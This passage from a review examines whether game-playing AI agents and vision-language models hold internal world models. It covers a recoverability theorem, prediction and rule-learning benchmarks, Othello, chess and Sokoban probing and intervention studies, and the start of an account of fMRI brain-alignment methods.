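In the theorem, δ limits how badly the agent can fail on any goal. A benchmark average can be high even when the agent always fails on some goals, and a single such goal makes the guarantee useless.

Richens and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They built random environments with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. Every agent failed completely at some goals. Even so, with goals of depth 50, a simplified version of the procedure recovered the transition probabilities with an average error of 0.157 for the least trained agents and 0.034 for the most trained. Increasing the depth to 600 lowered the error for the most trained agents only to 0.031, probably because the agents' knowledge of the environment now limited the accuracy.

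These agents had an explicit world model from the start and planned with it, but the procedure had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find a world model that an agent already has. It doesn't test whether a network trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

Nayebi proves a version of the theorem for average failure rates. Its bound on the average error includes a term that is slightly larger than the average failure rate and does not shrink as goals get longer. An agent that falls short by 30% on average could therefore be wrong about the transition probabilities by 0.3 on average, however far ahead it plans.

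Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue against requiring competence at every goal. They prove that if an agent chooses its moves from the current state alone and is not optimal, no δ below 1 will hold for goals of every length. They instead test one transition at a time, and show that an agent that performs well on goals specific to that transition must have an accurate estimate of it. An agent could therefore model doors well and enemies badly, as many game players probably do. Their method requires the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent against known rules.

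### Recoverable from the policy, but perhaps not used

Richens and colleagues call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, and conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They also acknowledge that the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), has a similar limit. It covers agents that adapt to many changes in their environment, but *Math for AI safety* notes that it leaves open how the model is represented inside the agent, or whether it is represented there.

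The theorem can apply to an agent that makes no predictions. Suppose an engineer works out the best move for every situation in the sticking-door goals, stores the moves in a lookup table and deletes the program that computed them. An agent that reads its moves from this table would be perfectly competent at these goals, and a researcher could recover the door's probability from its choices. But the agent would never predict whether the door will open, so it would not meet the condition that predictions affect its actions.

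One reply is that a real network couldn't store such a table, because the number of possible goals grows enormously with their length. To handle them all, it would have to compute its answers from something more compact, most obviously a transition function. This is plausible for a truly general agent, but this argument about storage is separate from the theorem. It is weaker for agents that are competent only at the limited set of goals the proof requires.

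Richens and colleagues give a different reason to look inside the network. They argue that a network's choices depend on its activations, so the activations of a sufficiently general agent must encode the model. But the procedure combines answers to many questions, and the network may process each question in a separate run, where the activations need to contain only enough to answer that question. Recording hidden states during a few minutes of ordinary play might therefore reveal very little of the transition function, even in an agent that satisfies the theorem.

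Probes of hidden states leave a similar gap. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) points out that decoding information from these states shows that it is available, but not that it affects the model's behaviour.

The procedure can also miss a model that exists. If an agent knows the rules but plans badly, it may not be competent enough for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the agent acts nearly optimally given its own beliefs. The procedure then recovers those beliefs, including false ones such as Claude Opus 4.7's theory about teleporting. But this assumes the agent has a world model, which is the point in question.

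When a game's rules are known, researchers can offer an agent the same pairs of goals and compare the probabilities implied by its choices with the game's actual probabilities, so they don't need the theorem's guarantee.

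## Behavioural tests of prediction and rule knowledge

A model's moves are only indirect evidence of what it expects to happen. Researchers can also ask it directly what a scene will look like after an action, whether a rule has changed, or which moves are still possible. The answers are still only outputs, but they can help distinguish a model that knows the rules but plans badly from one that never learned the rules.

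### Asking what happens next

Gao and colleagues designed their benchmark, WM-ABench, to test perception and prediction separately. It has more than 100,000 questions covering 23 abilities, with images from six simulated environments that include city streets, furnished rooms and a table with a robot arm. They ran 660 experiments on 15 VLMs.

The perception questions concern space, time, motion, quantity and visual features such as colour. For example, a model may see several frames of two moving objects and have to say which one is faster. In the prediction questions, the model sees a scene, is told or shown what is about to happen, and picks the next state from four images. Some questions involve one step, such as a car turning left. Others involve several steps in a row, or two causes at once, such as two balls hitting a third.

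In a test like this, a model can often rule out the wrong options without predicting anything. If the action is to push a red block and three of the four images show a blue one, the model can answer by matching colours. Gao and colleagues therefore made the wrong images with the simulator, either by applying a different action to the same scene or by applying the same action to an altered scene. The four images then look much alike, and a model has to predict the action's effect to choose between them.

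Qwen2-VL, an open model with 72 billion parameters, had the highest average on both perception (67.7%) and prediction (47.5%). Guessing would score 25% on the prediction questions, and people did far better than any model. Almost every model was close to guessing at identifying an object's path over several frames. This is a serious weakness for a game player, which has to track moving balls and enemies.

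A model's accuracy on one kind of event was a poor guide to its accuracy on similar ones. In one simulator, Qwen2-VL predicted the result of dropping an object 95.3% of the time but was close to chance on pushes. In another simulator, its accuracy on drops was only 59.2%, although those questions may also have been harder. The best model score on routes with several steps was 43.8%, compared with 90% for people.

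Gao and colleagues also varied one property of a scene at a time, and found that the models mixed up properties that should be independent. For example, they tended to judge that blue objects were moving faster than green ones. Changing the colours also affected counting accuracy, which typically deviated from its average by 5% of that average for Gemini 1.5 Pro and by 17% for Qwen2.5-VL. These mix-ups are failures of encoding, and they would also spoil a player's predictions.

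Perception errors like these might explain the poor predictions. To check, Gao and colleagues kept only the cases in which the models had correctly said whether something was moving, and what colour and shape it was. Accuracy on drops, slides and collisions hardly changed (by −1.1 to +4.0 percentage points), and they concluded that the models lack basic physical knowledge. But none of the three questions concerned the object's position, speed or direction, which determine what it will hit. A model could answer all three correctly and still predict badly because it had misjudged the motion, and the results on paths suggest that this was common.

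Newer models improved unevenly. On samples of 100 questions per task, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, correctly predicted the outcome of a driving action 81–85% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 98% for people. The newer models matched people at judging which of two objects was larger but hardly improved at judging which of two motions lasted longer.

All these models are much weaker than the ones that now complete ARC-AGI-3, so their scores provide little evidence of what the best current systems can predict. The scores are more relevant to the networks that Oota and colleagues compared with brain activity, which include a descendant of Qwen2-VL.

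### Learning new rules without a score

Much of WM-ABench concerns everyday physics, which a model could have learned in training. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposed WorldTest, which tests whether a player can learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment. The player first explores for as long as it likes, with no goal or reward, and can reset the environment at any time. It knows what type of task will follow but not the details. It then attempts a task that the researchers made by altering the environment or adding a goal to it.

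AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, which include Atari-like games, strategy games such as Nim, and simulations of things like plant growth. Each world comes with three tasks:

- **Prediction.** The player steps through a recorded sequence in which a mask covers part of the grid towards the end. It picks what lies behind the mask in the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection.** The player acts in a version of the world in which one rule changes partway through, and has to find the first frame that shows the change. Late answers earn partial credit, and early ones earn nothing.
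- **Planning.** The player has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement, this time without resets.

Change detection is an especially useful test because a player can't notice that a rule has changed unless it expected a particular result under the old rule.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people and collected 20 attempts at each problem. They report a human score of 90.2%, based on the 80th percentile for each problem, roughly the fourth- or fifth-best attempt. They chose this percentile because online participants vary a lot in effort. Each model had only one attempt, so the comparison favours people.

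| Player | Prediction | Change detection | Planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Random choices | 16.7% | – | 39.9% |

The random baseline for planning is the average chance of reaching the target within 1,000 random moves. Five of the six models scored below this baseline, though they probably made far fewer moves. In nine of the worlds, random play always reached the target, so success in those worlds is not evidence of a world model.

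Claude Opus 4.6, the newest of these models, was much better than o3 at prediction and planning but slightly worse at detecting changes in the rules.

Poor exploration may explain part of the gap between models and people. People tended to reset a world and then repeat almost the same actions, as an experimenter would to isolate the effect of one change. Claude 4 Sonnet did not reset at all in 31 of the 43 worlds. While exploring, people triggered 92.5% of a world's rules on average, and the five models in the original comparison triggered 69.3% to 82.5%. Those models also tended to score higher in worlds where they triggered more of the rules.

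In one world, Claude 4 Sonnet failed to notice that a blue cell could move by itself. The cell moved each time Claude pressed an arrow key, and Claude inferred that the left key moved it right and the other three moved it left. To check whether anything moved by itself, Claude tried a command meant for stepping through recordings. The grid stayed the same, and Claude noted that there was no automatic movement. Claude didn't mention the separate command for waiting a turn in its notes from this phase. In the test sequence, the cell moved on turns when the player only waited. Waiting a few turns during exploration would probably have revealed this.

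The wording of the instructions also affected scores. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged from 6.3% to 26.1% on problems from eight of the worlds, depending on the prompt. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn the rules.

### Same state, same future

Another approach is to examine which sequences of moves a network treats as possible. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed two measures for systems with a finite number of states and no element of chance. Sequence compression measures whether a network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Sequence distinction measures whether it finds the continuations that are possible from one state but not from another. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that any two states differ in at least one continuation, provided that states with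 identical futures count as one.

A tiny version of one of their examples, a variant of Connect Four, shows how the measures work. Two players take turns dropping discs into two columns, each with room for two discs, until both are full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column has room.

The histories 1, 2 and 2, 1 both leave one disc in column 1 and one in column 2. A network that has learned the game must therefore allow the same continuations after both.

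The histories 1 and 2 lead to different boards. Both columns still have room in either case, so the same next moves are legal, and a test of only the next move can't distinguish the boards. But column 1 has room for two more discs after 2 and only one more after 1. The shortest continuations that are legal after 2 but not after 1 are 1-1, 1-2-1 and 2-1-1.

Suppose one network always allows both columns. It treats the sequences 1, 2 and 2, 1 alike, so its compression is perfect, but it finds none of the three continuations that separate the boards. Another network starts in either column and then always alternates. All its moves are legal, but it fails on compression because it allows only column 1 after 1, 2 and only column 2 after 2, 1. It also finds just one of the three continuations, 1-2-1.

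A test of legal moves can be very misleading in larger games. On a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a network that has no information about the board and picks columns at random would choose a legal move in more than 99% of states.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. A transformer trained on shortest routes almost always named a legal next turn, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe identified the current intersection from the transformer's hidden states 91% of the time. But the transformer scored 0.10 on compression, where a correct map would score 1, and found 20% of the distinguishing continuations, where a correct map would find them all. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

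Another transformer was trained on random walks. It found nearly all the distinguishing continuations but scored only 0.50 on compression. Still, 97% of its routes were valid when half of its turns were random. So a network with a low compression score isn't always fragile, perhaps because the measure is strict. In the main results, a continuation counts as allowed if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%, so a tiny difference in probability near that cut-off can count as an error.

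Language models can show the same inconsistency. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in a set that Vafa and colleagues gave it, but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues would fit.

### What carries over to a new task

These measures test a network on the task it has already learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested how a network generalises when it learns a new task. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise beyond its examples in some ways rather than others. If a network has learned a game's states, it should generalise from one history to others that lead to the same state.

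In the two-column game, a researcher could randomly label every board 0 or 1 and train the network further on a few labelled histories. If the network learns that the history 1, 2 has the label 1, it should also answer 1 for the history 2, 1, because both lead to the same board. The researcher would repeat this with many random labellings and compute two scores. One measures how consistently the network gives the same answer for histories that lead to the same board, and the other measures how well it separates different boards.

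The researchers compared a transformer pretrained to predict moves in the board game Othello with one that started from random weights. The two were about equally consistent in giving the same answer for identical boards, with scores of 0.703 and 0.708. The pretrained model was worse at distinguishing different boards, scoring 0.624 against 0.843. Further tests suggested that networks trained on Othello grouped boards by which moves were legal next, even when the discs were in different places. This grouping is enough to predict legal moves, but it captures only part of the board state. A network that plays video games might likewise represent only what it needs to choose its next action.

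Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict gravitational force and looked for a formula that matched its force predictions. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's law, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. One formula included a planet's mass but not its distance from the sun. A comparison model given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law, so the task was possible.

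Kepler predicted orbits with geometric rules, without using forces, before Newton was born. A network that fails this test therefore doesn't generalise from the model the researcher had in mind, but it may have another. The changing formulas make it less likely that the transformer had any single law of gravitation. But further training may build on whichever features are easiest to adapt, so the network could contain information about the true state without using it.

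### Having predictions and using them

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* tested nine VLM agents on four kinds of task, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling in. At each step, an agent could either make a real move or try one in an exact copy of the environment and see the result, so it didn't need to predict anything itself.

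With the copy available, GPT-5's average success rate rose from 47% to 48%, and GPT-5-mini's from 41% to 43%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 20%, and the other six agents lost between four and eight points. The copy helped GPT-5 more in some games, raising its success rate from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban.

GPT-5 used the copy in only 21% of its attempts. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every attempt and lost the most, so using it more often did not guarantee success. When the researchers told agents to simulate each action before taking it, average scores fell in every task. Agents often repeated the same actions or kept making new plans without carrying them out, and sometimes misread the simulated result.

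The set-up may account for some of the decline. A simulated move uses up one of the agent's limited steps, just as a real one does, so an agent that checks every move has only half its steps left for play. It is unclear how much of the decline comes from misusing the predictions. But average gains were small at best, which suggests that correct predictions aren't enough to make these agents good planners. The Schema harness, which did raise scores on ARC-AGI-3, also supplied a procedure for planning.

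Warrier and colleagues ran a related test with a simple program that had the exact rules of every AutumnBench world. People still beat it on all three tasks. When planning, it searched at most ten moves ahead. To detect a rule change, it compared runs under the old and new rules, but in a world with random events, two runs can differ even under the same rules. A player can therefore have the exact rules and still do worse than people on AutumnBench.

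### Where the answers come from

A model that passes all these tests and plays the game well may still not use its correct predictions to choose its moves. For example, it could answer questions about doors and keys from its training text but play by habit. The questions may also prompt reasoning that the model never does while playing.

AutumnBench makes this less likely, because its rules are new and the planning task requires the player to act on what it has learned. But a model could still use a different method for each task. For example, it could fill in the masked content by recognising a familiar pattern, and reach the target by trial and error.

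A researcher can test whether a model's predictions and moves are connected by checking whether they contain the same mistakes. If a model wrongly predicts that red doors open without a key, and then keeps walking into red doors without one, the two errors probably have a common source. Claude Opus 4.7 similarly stated a mistaken theory about teleporting and played by it. But the common source might be a perceptual error, such as mistaking a red door for an open passage. The model might also have produced its prediction to fit a move it was already going to make.

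To find out whether a prediction affects a move, a researcher has to change the prediction and see whether the move changes. One way is to put a false rule in the prompt, but this shows only that the model can follow a rule it is given. To test the predictions a model makes by itself during play, researchers have to find and alter them in its hidden states.

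## Probing and altering the internal states of game-playing models

Researchers developed ways to read and alter hidden states in small networks trained on board games, and later studied larger models that process images and control robots.

### How probes and interventions work

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network playing the key-and-door game tracks whether the player holds the key. The researcher records the hidden state *h* at one layer over thousands of frames and takes the correct label for each frame, "key" or "no key", from the game's code. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, *w*·*h* + *b*, and outputs "key" if the result is above zero. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, not the network's weights. The researcher then tests the probe on games it has not seen.

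A probe's high accuracy means little without a baseline. If the player lacks the key in 90% of frames, a probe that always predicts "no key" is right 90% of the time. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself from information that the network merely passes along. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and, for comparison, train the same kind of probe on the raw input or on a copy of the network with random weights.

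A probe that outperforms these controls still shows only that the hidden state contains the information, not that the network uses it. For example, a hidden state might consist of two numbers, one recording whether the player has the key and the other the distance to the door. If the network's moves depend only on the distance, a probe could use the first number to tell perfectly whether the player has the key, but changing that number would never change a move.

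An intervention tests this directly. The simplest replaces *h* with *h* + α*w*, which pushes the hidden state with strength α in the direction the probe associates with "key". If the network now moves a player without a key into the locked door, its moves depend on that information. An equally strong push in a random direction serves as a control, since any large disturbance can change a move.

### Boards inside Othello and chess networks

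Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both methods to Othello, a game in which players place discs to trap lines of their opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. It received only lists of squares, such as C5, and never the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. When they left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

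A probe identified the contents of each square from the network's hidden states with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then edited the hidden states until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. Without the edit, the average was 2.68. The method worked equally well for boards that can't arise in legal play, which the network could not have encountered in training.

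These probes were small neural networks, because linear ones had been wrong more than 20% of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes failed because Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of whoever moves next. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so no single weighted sum can give the colour on every turn. A linear probe trained to predict "mine" or "yours" was 99.6% accurate, and adding its vectors to the hidden states changed the network's predictions as reliably as the earlier edits. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

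Nanda and colleagues also found a direction that encodes which discs the latest move flipped. This is closer to a transition function than a representation of the board is, because it encodes how an action changed the state.

Othello-GPT learned from artificial games, but the results carry over to human ones. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained networks on the text of 16 million chess games between people. A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights. Karvonen then edited the hidden states to delete a piece that the network was about to move, without changing the input text. The share of its moves that were legal on the board without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. The edit also blurred the network's representation of where other pieces were.

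### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Those boards describe the present. To choose moves by prediction, a network also has to represent what might happen next.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with a search through possible games, but they removed the search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

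Activation patching replaces part of a model's hidden state with the corresponding part from a slightly altered position. The chess model Leela keeps a separate vector for each square, so researchers could patch one square at a time. The square where the player's *following* move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Patching it in a middle layer reduced the odds of the correct immediate move by an amount that would lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square of the immediate move, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. A probe also predicted the later move with 92% accuracy.

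Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to need look-ahead, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this depends strongly on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied the same tests to puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concluded that learned preferences can override its look-ahead.

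Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined an agent that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from reward alone, with no built-in transition function. At each layer, the agent's hidden state has 32 numbers for each square of the grid. From these numbers, a linear probe could predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends and sometimes changed when they led to a dead end.

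To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the agent's hidden states to mark the short route as unused and to mark the first step of the long route, but left the agent to plan the remaining steps. With edits to the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Edits using random vectors of similar size had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

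*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network represents its own actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained part of the mechanism. Certain channels of the hidden state represent directions of movement, and the weights connecting them extend a planned route square by square. For example, they extend a planned push to the right by one more square to the right. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop a route and can erase its last few steps. Wiping the stored values of these 59 channels at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping those of the 37 other channels reduced it by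 10.5%.

The highest success rates in such experiments can be the least informative. In the 2025 study, editing the channels that hold the next action changed the agent's move 99.7% of the time, but this shows only that those channels carry the decision. The weights that extend a route are more important evidence of a world model because they represent how actions change positions.

This Sokoban network comes close to meeting all three conditions for an internal world model, although nobody designed it to have one. However, it was trained for a very long time on a single game, in which the whole grid was visible and nothing moved unless the agent moved it. A foundation model playing an unfamiliar game has not had this kind of training.

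### Vision-language and action models

Probing results are harder to interpret when a model takes images as input. Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, so it has to infer the board position from them. When a VLM is given a picture of the scene, a probe that reads an object's position from its hidden states may only be recovering what the picture shows. A better test is to probe for facts missing from the current frame, such as where a hidden object is or what will happen next.

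In the shell game, a player follows a ball hidden under one of several moving cups. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) describes a VLM with a recurrent memory that learns to track hidden objects through a video. The model answers directly, without writing out intermediate steps or calling another program. If the cups look alike in the last frame, a correct answer has to depend on information that the network has carried forward from earlier frames.

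Two groups have probed OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is an action model that controls robots. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and learned by imitating nearly a million demonstrations. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded a version of it moving bowls in the LIBERO simulator. They trained linear probes on all 33 sets of hidden states, from the input embedding to the last layer. Some probes predicted relations between objects, such as whether the bowl was on the plate, and others predicted the state of the task, such as whether the arm had grasped the bowl or should move towards it. Both kinds were more than 90% accurate at most layers.

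That figure may be less impressive than it sounds. Lu and colleagues discarded facts that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but did not balance true and false cases for the rest. For a fact that is true in 5% of frames, always answering "false" gives 95% accuracy. They also recorded only successful attempts, in which events usually happen in the same order, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far the attempt had progressed. They had expected object relations to appear in earlier layers than task states but found no such pattern, possibly because much of the information was already easy to read from the visual input.

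These probes test only encoding, because they pair each hidden state with facts about the same moment. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) tested prediction in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*. They averaged OpenVLA's representation of the image into a single vector, *e*, and trained probes to predict how it would change over the next *K* steps, *e*(*t* + *K*) − *e*(*t*). Predicting the future vector itself would have been too easy, because consecutive frames are almost identical.

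The table shows how much of the variation in these changes the best probe explained on test data (R²) for four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Tasks | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Accuracy rises with distance because a single step changes the scene so little that noise dominates. In every case, the best probe given hidden states outperformed the best probe given only the image vector, though 12 of the 16 probes in the table received both inputs. Hidden states from the middle layers were generally the most useful. Molinari and colleagues concluded that OpenVLA has an implicit world model.

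The probes' success has another possible explanation. When the arm is on its way to a bowl, the bowl will probably be in the air 30 steps later. A probe could predict this from a hidden state that represented only the current scene and the intention to grasp the bowl, even if the network had no information about what would happen if the gripper stayed open. Lu and colleagues had found information about the next subgoal in a version of the same network. Because Molinari and colleagues recorded only what happened under OpenVLA's own policy, their probes can't show whether the network predicts the consequences of possible actions or only represents what the robot is about to do.

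Versions of OpenVLA further trained on the LIBERO tasks fit this explanation less well. They should have had clearer plans, yet their hidden states had a smaller advantage over the image vector. An early version of OpenVLA also showed little advantage. Training therefore matters, but these comparisons don't show whether the network learns plans or the consequences of actions.

A better test would hold the scene fixed and vary the action. *ObjDream* (2026) comes close to this with an action model trained to predict where objects will be. The researchers removed the proposed action from the predictor's input or replaced it with one from another moment in the same task. The predictions were most accurate with the original action, which indicates that the predictor uses it. *ObjDream* explicitly avoids claiming that the model can predict the results of arbitrary actions. The experiment also does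 not show that the prediction affects the action.

In models like this, finding information about the future is no surprise, because developers put it there. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) describes a common method. During training, a small added network turns the VLM's hidden states *x* into a vector, and the developers penalise any mismatch with a representation *z* of the coming frames:

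loss = 1 − cos(MLP(*x*), *z*)

The loss is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. After training, the developers discard the added network, but its effect on the hidden states remains. *VLA-Δ* (2026) cites two designs that make the prediction more explicit. WorldVLA generates actions and future images within a single model, while VLA-JEPA predicts compact representations instead of images.

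A predictive representation counts towards a world model whether it emerged by itself or developers trained the network to form it. But training a network to predict doesn't guarantee that its actions depend on the predictions. To check, researchers would have to edit the predicted future and see whether the robot changes course, as Bush and colleagues did with a Sokoban agent. Molinari and colleagues could not do this because their averaging had removed the locations of objects in the image.

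The same experiment would work on a VLM playing a grid game. A researcher could show it two levels that differ only in the position of the door, copy the relevant hidden states from its run on one level into its run on the other, and see whether it moves toward the door's position in the picture or the position encoded in the copied states. Changing the model's prediction of where an enemy will be in three steps would be harder, but would test whether the model predicts future states as well as encoding the current one.

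### One board model or many local rules?

Even for Othello-GPT, researchers disagree about whether the network works out the board with a general method or with many local rules whose combined output resembles that of a general method. They agree that a board can be read from its hidden states and that editing this board changes the model's moves.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) gives the main evidence for local rules. One such rule is roughly that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is wrong when B4 or C4 is the player's own, and later layers then have to correct it. The paper also reports 610 neurons that each responded almost exactly when one of a few patterns of discs made a particular move legal. Such neurons in three layers covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns that can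 make a move legal. Other neurons tracked how many moves had been played, which helps because corner moves, for example, are rarely legal early on.

Nanda and colleagues found a further sign of shortcuts. In the second half of a game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board first became readable in. With few empty squares left, it may not need the whole board to identify them. But editing its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so the shortcuts had not entirely replaced that representation.

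Commenters on the post by Lin and colleagues replied that a transformer of this size could hardly work any other way. A person updates the board after every move, up to 60 times in sequence, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers and can't feed a finished board back into earlier ones. Many local checks running in parallel may be how such a network implements a general method. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, successfully probed the board even in a single-layer network, which shows that a readable board requires little sequential computation.

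The main evidence that the network represents a coherent board is how well it generalises. Li and colleagues' edits worked even on impossible positions, where rules of thumb about typical games should have failed more often. Vafa and colleagues found that the network trained on random games did well on sequence compression and distinction, and still produced almost perfect games when they forced unexpected moves on it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello learned very similar board features, and matched these features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

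A second Othello-GPT shows that a probe can read the board from a model's internal states even when the model lacks a coherent world model. Li and colleagues trained it on about 112,000 championship games, less than 1% of the number of random games used to train the first. A probe could still read its board with an error rate of 9.4%, and about 95% of its top predictions were legal moves. But it failed Vafa and colleagues' tests as soon as play included unexpected moves. Karvonen's results suggest that it failed because it had too little training data, not because the games were played by humans, since a chess network trained on 16 million human games represented the board much more accurately.

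Recent work has shifted from probing for the state of the board to probing for the rules. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained probes that could distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs and moving out of turn. They also built a label-free detector that measures how much the hidden state changes from one turn to the next. Given one legal and one illegal move, it ranked them correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a model that had learned only a collection of local rules would also respond differently to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses the information they decoded.

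*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process that fits both accounts, in which the network updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. Local rules could carry out both steps, and if they give the right board after every possible history, they are a way of computing it. The world-model question therefore depends on where the rules fail. The network trained on random games very rarely fails, but the championship network starts to fail just outside the games it learned from. A foundation model shown a new video game could easily do the same, so a probe would need testing on layouts and events unlike those used to train it.

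### The missing comparison

In Othello, researchers know what to look for because the rules define the state exactly. A network playing a video game might represent many more things, such as individual objects, distances, threats, subgoals, or some mixture that nobody has thought to label. A probe can find only what its labels describe, and its accuracy doesn't show whether a competent player would represent the game that way.

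Botos and colleagues similarly write that interpretability "lacks reference to representations from other intelligent systems performing the same task". They propose using people's brain activity as they learn and play the same games, because people's moves alone don't reveal how they represent a game.

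## How brain alignment during gameplay is measured

To measure brain alignment, researchers scan people while they play, feed the same game states to a network, and fit a regression that predicts the brain activity from the network's hidden states. The regression resembles a probe, but it predicts a brain signal instead of a fact about the game. The resulting correlation means little unless one knows what data the researchers tested the regression on and which simpler explanations they ruled out.

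### What the scanner records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the firing of neurons only indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons become more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygenated blood, which changes the magnetic signal. This blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal peaks around five seconds after the activity and takes longer to fade. The scanner records one time series for each voxel, a cube of tissue a few millimetres wide that contains a very large number of neurons. Researchers usually blend each voxel's signal with those of its neighbours, which reduces noise but blurs fine detail.

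Each brain scan in these recordings took two seconds. The games ran at about 20 frames per second, so each scan covered roughly 40 frames, during which a player could make several moves. If a player picks up a key and opens a door three seconds later, the brain's responses to the two events overlap in any voxel that reacts to both.

### Learning games in the scanner

The main studies use the same recordings. Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023), in *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, scanned 32 adults as they learned to play Atari-style games. Each person played six games, with nine 60-second levels per game. A level restarted after each win or loss, and the next level began when the minute was up, whether or not the player had won. Each person completed six scanner runs of about nine and a half minutes. Each run had three levels from each of three games, so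 every game appeared in three runs.

The games are written in the Video Game Description Language, which defines a game by its object types, what happens when objects touch, and what counts as winning or losing. Objects appeared as coloured squares with abstract symbols. The experimenters told players that the colours and symbols only showed which objects were of the same type, so players had to discover the rules by playing.

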